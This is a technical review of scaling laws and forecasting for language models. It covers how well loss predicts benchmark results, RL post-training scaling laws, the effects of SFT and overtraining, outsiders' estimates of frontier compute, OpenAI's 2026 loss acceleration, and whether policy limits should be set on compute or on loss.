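The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the correct answers differed by 0.74. For Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data, this difference was at most 0.16. A researcher who chose a dataset by average loss on general text would pick the Pile, even though the FineWeb-Edu models did much better on the tasks.

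The evidence is limited because Mayilvahanan's team trained their own models only up to the usual 20 tokens per parameter and used published models for most of the larger sizes. They also measured the loss on correct answers, not accuracy, so two models that match by this measure could still assign different probabilities to the wrong options. The finding is still useful for research on architectures and optimizers, because it suggests that a lower loss on the same data will usually mean better performance. Lourie and colleagues relied on this relation in the tuning experiments described earlier.

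The same reasoning fails when comparing training datasets. Changing the dataset changes both the loss a model reaches and what that loss implies about its abilities, and the comparison also depends on the text used to measure loss. The models trained on the Pile had a low average loss partly because the Pile was one of the five validation sets. On FineWeb-Edu text, their loss was 3.32, compared with 2.90 for the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. This is another reason to doubt rankings of datasets by their loss on the Pile.

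Developers choosing between datasets therefore need to measure performance on the intended tasks directly, or at least the loss on those tasks' correct answers. To forecast a production run, they also have to refit the conversion from loss to score whenever the data changes, including when training switches to better data late in the run. That switch can improve benchmark scores by more than the change in general loss would suggest.

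## Predicting what a model will do after post-training

Benchmark forecasts from loss describe the base model, before post-training. Users usually get a model that has also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), and both stages can change its scores a great deal. To forecast the released model's scores, a developer also has to predict the effects of these stages.

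### Why pretraining laws do not cover RL

SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining, but RL with checkable rewards replaces it:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks each one and gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
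4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most of the studies below use it or a close variant. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

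Progress therefore depends on how often the model already finds a correct answer. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1% this chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. A pretraining law predicts how much probability a model gives to text that people wrote. It has no term for how often the model's own long answers succeed, or for the amount of RL that follows.

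### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a separate law to RL, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, their law is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

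The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the score would level off at 0.645. The team continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours.

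This forecast was easier than the pretraining forecasts that extrapolated over a factor of 300 in compute, because the curve had mostly flattened before the forecast began. According to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the compute brought it to 98%.

A short run does not reveal the ceiling, because when C is far below C_mid the law reduces to

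R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

A high ceiling with a late midpoint then looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and B is 1.7. One curve has a ceiling of 0.645 and a midpoint of 10,900 GPU-hours, and another has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 7,900. The curves differ by only 0.002 after 3,000 GPU-hours, but by 0.14 after 100,000.

Short runs can also favour the wrong recipe. The table uses the constants that Khatri and colleagues fitted for two batch sizes, again assuming a starting score of 0.30.

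| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Batch of 768 answers | Batch of 2,048 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only after about 38,000 GPU-hours, but most of the team's comparisons stopped at 16,000 or earlier. The fitted ceilings, 0.645 and 0.610, would still identify the better batch size if the runs were long enough to determine them. Three runs of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

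The law cannot predict a collapse in training. One widely used recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the program cut off more and more answers for exceeding the length limit. In smaller-batch runs, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the score on the held-back problems was still rising. A good fit to the curve therefore does not guarantee progress on other tasks.

How much a single change helped also depended on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the model's output probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe but made little difference in the final one. Researchers who test changes one at a time on a weak RL recipe may overestimate their benefit, as with the architectural changes discussed earlier.

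### RL on larger models

Khatri's law applies to one model at a time. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for a law that also covers model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times, and tested them on 500 others. Their law is

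log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of wrong answers, and X is either the compute or the number of training problems. The slope k(N) measures how quickly a model of size N learns, and E(N) sets the level of the curve. Larger models learn faster, but k(N) approaches a limit, K_max, as N grows.

Constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same functional form fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The slope grew little above 32 billion parameters. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps.

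This law puts no limit on improvement short of zero errors, so it predicts that enough RL will solve every problem. Khatri's team got this false result when they fitted a power law to a long run. The two studies are compatible if Tan's runs ended before the curve began to flatten, which seems likely because one pass over 50,000 problems in batches of 512 takes about 100 updates, whereas Khatri's longest run had 7,400. Tan and colleagues also describe the straight line as a feature of the phase of rapid improvement. Their law is useful for comparing model sizes early in RL but not for predicting where a long run will end.

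Repeating problems did much less harm than repeating data does in pretraining, probably because the model writes new answers on every pass. With the total number of training problems fixed, the team saw no significant loss from using each problem up to 25 times, though 100 times caused overfitting. The gains were mostly in mathematics. Scores on programming and general science barely rose, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A forecast of one RL score is therefore of little use for predicting the model's other abilities.

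### From pretraining loss to the result of RL

Both of these laws start from finished base models, so they don't help a developer decide how much pretraining to do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied that question in chess, where small models can learn to play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. For SFT they used puzzles with written-out lines of play, and in RL they rewarded a model only if it found every move of a puzzle's solution. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

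Most of these runs ended well before the ceiling, so the team replaced Khatri's curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10^20 FLOP. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from using ten times as much RL compute.

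Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and level was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the reference amount of RL. The slope g correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and model size had a smaller effect on it. More pretraining therefore gave a model a better starting point and made it improve faster during RL.

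The method may explain part of the agreement at the highest reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. The smaller models' runs probably ended well below that, so their scores there are extrapolations along the fitted line and depend on its slope, which rises with pretraining. But the correlation was already 0.93 at the lowest reference amount, so the basic relation does not depend on this extrapolation.

The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget. Among the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to estimate that the best share is about 20% at budgets that suit a 50-million-parameter model and 28% at budgets that suit a 680-million-parameter model. The best split of the pretraining budget between parameters and tokens stayed close to Hoffmann's rule.

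These shares are measured in operations rather than money. RL involves generating text, which uses chips inefficiently, so the cheapest split would probably include less RL. The best split also depends on the goal. RL raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often raised that chance more.

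To see whether the pattern extends to language, Shen's team pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They made 14 finished checkpoints from this run by lowering the learning rate at different points, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL. Lower loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and the gains from RL grew with the number of pretraining tokens, as before. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show how the slope depends on size or whether the best RL share grows with the budget.

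The chess experiments also lack much of what makes language difficult. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, each puzzle has one accepted solution, and solving it requires no knowledge of the world. Shen's team therefore does not offer the fitted constants as predictions for language models. The law is also a straight line with no upper limit, so it should fail once RL brings a model close to its best possible performance. On easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to that point, the measured slopes were too low.

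### When a better SFT score misleads

Shen's team gave every model the same SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) kept the original model fixed and varied the SFT instead. Companies often have separate teams for SFT and RL, and the SFT team usually hands over its highest-scoring model. Kang's team found that this model is often not the best starting point for RL.

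Training for eight passes over the same SFT examples gave a higher score before RL than training for two, but a lower score after RL. SFT on only the shortest worked solutions raised scores quickly, probably because those solutions resembled what the model would have written anyway, but it led to worse results after RL than SFT on a random selection of solutions. For one Qwen3 model, SFT greatly improved the score before RL but did not improve the score after it.

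Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on reasoning examples held out from SFT. When a model overfits the SFT examples, this loss rises even while its benchmark score improves. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. RL mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally, so pass@64 gives an idea of how much RL can improve the model.

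The table shows the rank correlation between each measure before RL and the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after it.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Score from one attempt | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
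| | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

By the conversion used earlier for datasets, the share of pairs in the right order rises from roughly three quarters to about nine tenths. Held-out loss works only when all candidates learn from the same kind of examples, because otherwise it also reflects how similar the test examples are to each training set. Measuring pass@64 requires at least 64 long answers per problem, but this still takes far less compute than RL runs that took up to five days each.

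The evidence covers only mathematics and one RL method. The final scores were also the best from several runs and checkpoints, so a developer who can do only one run should expect less accurate predictions. Pass@64 is not a strict limit on what RL can achieve. On hard chess puzzles, Shen's team found that RL raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, though it also made some wrong moves more likely.

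Kang's and Shen's results are consistent. A higher score before RL is a good sign for performance after RL when it comes from better pretraining followed by the same SFT, but a much weaker sign when it comes from repeating SFT examples or choosing easy ones.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, more directly challenge the idea that better pretraining leads to a better final model. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on an instruction-following dataset, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percentage points lower on an instruction-following test than the one from 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on general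 benchmarks, scoring about the same as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

The team's explanation is that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. In models of 15 to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights and found that it did more damage the longer a model had trained. The loss after adding noise fell at first, because the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the additional damage, then rose as the damage grew faster than the benefit. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

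This can happen in a simple mathematical model, a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise. If noise with standard deviation γ is later added to all the weights, it raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ more than it would have without that feature, where d is the width of the network. Further pretraining therefore lowers the loss after noise is added only while the next feature is stronger than 2dγ². Real language models are much more complicated, but weak features learned late in training could plausibly be fragile in the same way.

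Several differences could reconcile this result with Shen's:

- **Length of pretraining.** OLMo-1B got worse after fine-tuning only beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the longest run in Shen's language experiment had 200. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model after 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 per parameter.
- **Size of the updates.** Larger changes to the weights did more damage. Khatri's team used a learning rate of 3 × 10^−5 for SFT and 5 × 10^−7 for RL, 60 times lower, so RL may disturb a model less. Springer's team did not test RL.
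- **Choice of test.** Shen's team measured only the skill they were training. Much of the damage in Springer's experiments was to other abilities. When the team trained models to handle images, for example, longer pretraining kept improving the image score but sometimes lowered scores on text.
- **Similarity of the stages.** Shen's models learned chess or mathematics in every stage. In Springer's theory, fine-tuning does harm when its task differs enough from pretraining.

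The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones had both more training and a lower learning rate. Springer's team removed this difference in their small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run. But they used a cosine schedule, which exaggerated the effect of training length in the quantization experiments described earlier. Repeating the test with a warmup-stable-decay schedule would show how much of the effect comes from the amount of text. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that pretraining without learning-rate decay improves SFT, which also suggests that the schedule matters.

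Developers who overtrain a small model to reduce the compute needed to run it should therefore fine-tune a few checkpoints saved during pretraining, and tune the learning rate separately for each one. A lower rate can preserve the model's existing abilities, but if it is too low, the model does not learn the new task well.

### A ranking of methods that changes with model size

Small experiments can also mislead a developer who is choosing a post-training method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Several learn from better and worse answers collected in advance. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one, measured against the original model. Another, SimPO, leaves out the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length.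 The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO variant | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

Among methods that learn from a fixed set of answers, SimPO was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. One form of RL did much worse than SimPO at 1.5 billion, scoring 5.2%, but Li did not run RL on the two larger model sizes.

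The results come from few independent runs, especially for the larger models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the main results are averages over three random seeds, and at 3 billion they use only one or two. At 7 billion, a software bug made runs with different seeds identical, so each result is effectively from a single run. Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters, but trained all parameters in the main comparison at smaller sizes. LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion, so it is a less likely cause of the reversal, though still a possible one.

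Much of the reversal seems to come from how the models format their answers. The scores above count an answer only if it follows the required format. A more lenient method, which looks for the number anywhere in the response, lowers SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters by 4.9 points, to about 80.9%, and raises SFT's by 3.9, to about 80.3%. The remaining difference is well within the test's statistical error. At 1.5 billion parameters, format explains little of SimPO's deficit. These results suggest that SimPO's large disadvantage disappeared in the bigger model, but they don't show that SimPO became better at mathematics than SFT.

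The ranking also depended on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, they spanned only 0.54 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Li also compared 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than the original. But the best variant was 4.1 points ahead and missed the strict threshold for significance, so the test could have missed useful differences of a few points. Every method in the main comparison used the same learning rate at every size, and tuning each method separately might change their order, as in the optimizer comparisons.

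### Comparing models after the same fine-tuning

Li's results also show that comparing models before training them on a task can be misleading. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with lenient marking. Most of its apparent weakness was a failure to follow the answer format, and SFT halved the gap between the two scores. Ranking base models by strict scores would therefore partly measure their familiarity with the format.

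Giving every candidate the same training before the test should reduce such accidental differences. Shen's experiments support this. Pretraining loss predicted the chess models' scores better after they had all practised the task through a large amount of RL than after SFT alone. In the mathematics experiment, loss and score also became more closely related as RL compute increased. However, this is only indirect evidence about models from different developers, because the chess models shared one design and the mathematics checkpoints came from a single run.

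The same recipe may also suit some models better than others. Springer's team found that the best fine-tuning learning rate can change as pretraining gets longer, so a fixed rate could favour the less trained model. Fine-tuning each candidate at two or three learning rates and comparing the best results can correct for this. If repeating RL for every candidate would take too much compute, pass@64 after the same SFT is a reasonable substitute, although Kang's team tested it on different versions of one model, not on models with different pretraining.

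## Forecasting frontier models from outside the laboratories

Investors, regulators and independent researchers also want to know how good the next frontier models (the most capable of their time) will be, but unlike developers, they can't train more small models to check a forecast they doubt. The companies that train frontier models rarely disclose the models' size, data or training compute. An outsider therefore either applies a published scaling law to an estimate of the compute or extends the trend in earlier models' performance.

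### Laws and trends

A scaling law predicts what happens when a developer keeps the training recipe and changes only the scale. A trend over time records what happened while compute, data and methods all changed, at a pace that depended on each company's plans. A simple formula connects the two:

L = E + k × (G × C)^(−p)

C is training compute, and E, k and p are constants fitted to an old recipe. G is the efficiency of the current recipe relative to the old one, so with G = 2 a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same loss. The formula treats this gain as equal at every scale, but the comparisons of architectures showed that it often isn't. A scaling law holds G at 1 and describes the effect of C. Over the years the loss falls because the product G × C, or effective compute, grows. If a company suddenly gets a much larger cluster or finds better methods, the loss falls faster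 even though E, k and p have not changed.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods that an outsider could use. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human preferences, and convert that into a score. The paper backtests the methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the already known scores of newer ones. Backtesting is a sensible check, but if the trend was steady throughout the test period, a good result doesn't show whether the trend is about to change.

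### Estimating the compute of a closed model

An outsider can estimate training compute by guessing the number of parameters N and tokens D and calculating 6ND, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Errors multiply in both methods. If the guesses for N and D are each twice the true value, the compute estimate is four times the true value.

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of how much compute frontier models take to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that public estimates had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, he wrote, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. A forecaster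 who assumed that compute would triple each year after that would have expected a frontier run in 2026 to take about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. This suggests one way estimates can come out too high. An outsider who sees a much better model and assumes the recipe has stayed the same will attribute the whole improvement to compute.

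A wrong estimate of a model's training compute causes only a small error in its predicted loss. If an outsider believes that a run of 10^26 FLOP used three times that much, the reducible loss in Hoffmann's formula falls from about 0.11 to 0.09, so the forecast is 0.02 too low. The choice between Hoffmann's original constants and the later refit matters more, since it shifts the forecast by 0.08 even at Llama 3's smaller budget.

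Neither set of constants describes the recipe the company used. An outsider who overestimates compute threefold and overlooks a threefold gain in efficiency will predict the right loss, because the two errors cancel in G × C. The forecast will look successful, but the outsider will still misjudge what a limit on compute would achieve.

### OpenAI's loss since 2022

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives them as log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

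Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 base models, all measured on one fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and held out of training. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

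Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had known the earlier losses and extended the first line. The table compares that forecast with the second line.

| | Earlier trend extended | Fitted trend after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per year | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| Fall from February to November 2026 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| Time for the loss to fall by 0.1 | 4.5 years | 7.7 months |

By November 2026, the forecast loss would have been 0.10 too high, making the predicted perplexity about 11% higher than the actual one. This error is larger than the improvement between GPT-3.5 and the break in the trend. The earlier trend would not have reached the actual November 2026 loss until about mid-2031.

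The size of the break is uncertain because few models came after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If we keep the earlier slope at 0.022, this range would put the forecaster's error between 0.05 and 0.15.

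Extending the trend failed here, but that alone does not show that any fitted law was wrong. Suppose that the reducible loss on this code was 0.5 in February 2026 and that p was 0.154, as in Hoffmann's formula. A fall of 0.017 then takes 1.2 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.117 takes 5.6 times as much. The same law can fit both slopes if effective compute grew much faster in 2026. The required growth depends heavily on the irreducible loss. If that were 0.2 higher, the reducible loss would be 0.3, and the larger fall would take about 25 times as much effective compute. To test a law, one would need to know how much compute was used to train each model and have some assurance that the recipe had stayed the same.

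### Explanations for the break

The earlier slope may be a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI could have improved its base models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. If OpenAI could reach that loss in early 2025 by training a larger model, the flat stretch partly reflects which models it chose to build.

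In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) offers a more specific account and criticizes METR for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved the problem, it applied those improvements all at once, then used spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw treats the account as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certainly true.

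Anthropic's figures give this account some support. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and METR added a comparison to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A stall at OpenAI would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic sped up at all. Something that affected both companies, such as more compute for experiments or AI systems that help with research, may also have contributed.

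The next forecast depends heavily on how one explains the break. If 2026 was a year of catching up, extending the slope of 0.156 would repeat the earlier mistake in the other direction. The average since 2022, including the recent fall, is only about 0.045 a year.

Measurement could also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. It has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If a model had a loss of 0.50 per token and the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.526 per token. That increase would cancel more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change in 2024 could therefore have made the first line too flat, but it could not have caused a steep fall two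 years later.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out text. A small sample makes each measured loss less certain, but much of the error should cancel in comparisons between models that predict the same text. The choice of text is a more serious worry. As the experiments on loss and training data showed, adding code to the training mixture lowers the loss on code more than the loss on other text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may still produce gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models may have improved less on ordinary language than these figures suggest.

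Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of date. If all 13 models lay close to one curve, faster growth in compute could explain the break. If the 2026 models lay well below the older models' curve, better methods or data would have to explain much of the break. OpenAI could then train a small model with its 2026 recipe and an earlier year's compute, as Davidson recommends, to separate the effect of the recipe from that of compute. Measuring losses on several kinds of text, per byte instead of per token, would show how much the code and the tokenizer matter.

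Companies have reasons to keep such data private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### When loss and capability disagree

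A forecaster who followed benchmark scores would have reached a quite different conclusion about the same years. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its successor o3 scored 147.1 four months later. During that time, OpenAI's releases showed little lasting improvement in base-model loss.

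The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Three METR researchers have suggested a reason, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Both indices let models write at length, so models that make better use of extra output tokens can score higher even if their loss stays the same. If OpenAI relied more on longer reasoning before 2026 and more on better base models afterwards, the indices could have kept rising at a steady rate while the loss began to fall faster.

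This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that RL adds abilities that pretraining loss does not capture. It also casts doubt on Raschka's remark that loss still tracks perceived performance well. Users saw large improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that hardly appear in the loss, though the remark may be true of the 2026 models.

Combining companies into one trend can also mislead forecasters. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the index by company in a series of posts called *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by a factor of about two, but OpenAI led the industry after the first break and Anthropic caught up after the second. Someone who tracks only the best available model could mistake this for two accelerations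 of the whole field. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break was the same shift to large-scale RL, arriving later. If so, a forecaster would have no reason to expect a third doubling of the pace.

### Limits on compute and limits on loss

These disagreements also affect policy, because a limit on AI development has to be set on something measurable. Training compute has been the usual choice because developers know it before a run begins and inspectors can check it against the number of chips. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any run above 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have stayed below that threshold. As training recipes become more efficient, developers can build more capable models under the same compute limit.

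Pachocki proposes instead that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. AI developers use many techniques, but in his view most of them harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Progress in prediction, which loss measures, should therefore underlie progress in many separate abilities.

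Limits based on loss have a great advantage over limits based on compute. Loss falls when methods improve, so developers can't avoid the limit by using a more efficient recipe. They already track loss for their own research, and they can predict it from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company could therefore learn in advance that a planned model would probably cross a limit, provided the small runs used the same recipe.

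Kaplan also wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and has offered to work on common measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. At Anthropic, large-scale RL greatly raised scores on the ECI but left the loss almost unchanged. OpenAI's own record from 2023 to 2025 supports this objection, since a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress of those years. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, so the objection applies mainly to relying on loss alone.

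Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and the earlier experiments show how. In the test by Luo's team, cutting the learning rate eventually lowered the loss by about 0.09. That is most of the 0.117 drop in OpenAI's loss between February and November 2026, although the two figures come from different text. A company could measure its base model before the learning-rate decay and finish the decay in a stage it counts as mid-training. It could also hold back code until after the measurement. A workable rule would have to specify the test text and when in training the loss is measured, and someone outside the company would have to check both.

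The third drawback is that a limit on loss could encourage companies to put more compute into RL. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way without bringing them any closer to the limit. The rule itself would then make loss a much less meaningful measure. A limit on total training compute, including RL, would avoid this problem but would still reward efficiency.

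Even an honest measurement of loss would not settle where to set the limits. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at a given loss is therefore somewhat arbitrary and does not correspond to a known danger. Companies also can't yet use the same limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured their losses on different text. Mowshowitz thinks comparing models from the same company would be useful enough at first.

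Some of the acceleration may call for a limit on a different quantity. METR estimated that Anthropic's research has sped up and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. In one model that he uses, research progress is proportional to

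labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and research compute makes it twice as fast. Accounting for the extra research compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% and concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. Such rules would cover the many experiments that lead to a better recipe, but a limit on each training run would not. The exact share depends on how closely Anthropic matched compute to labour, which outsiders can't observe.

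Regulators need a forecast to decide how far apart to set successive limits, whatever quantity they choose. A limit 0.1 below the current loss would have left more than four years to develop better monitoring at OpenAI's earlier pace, but would leave less than eight months at the pace of 2026.
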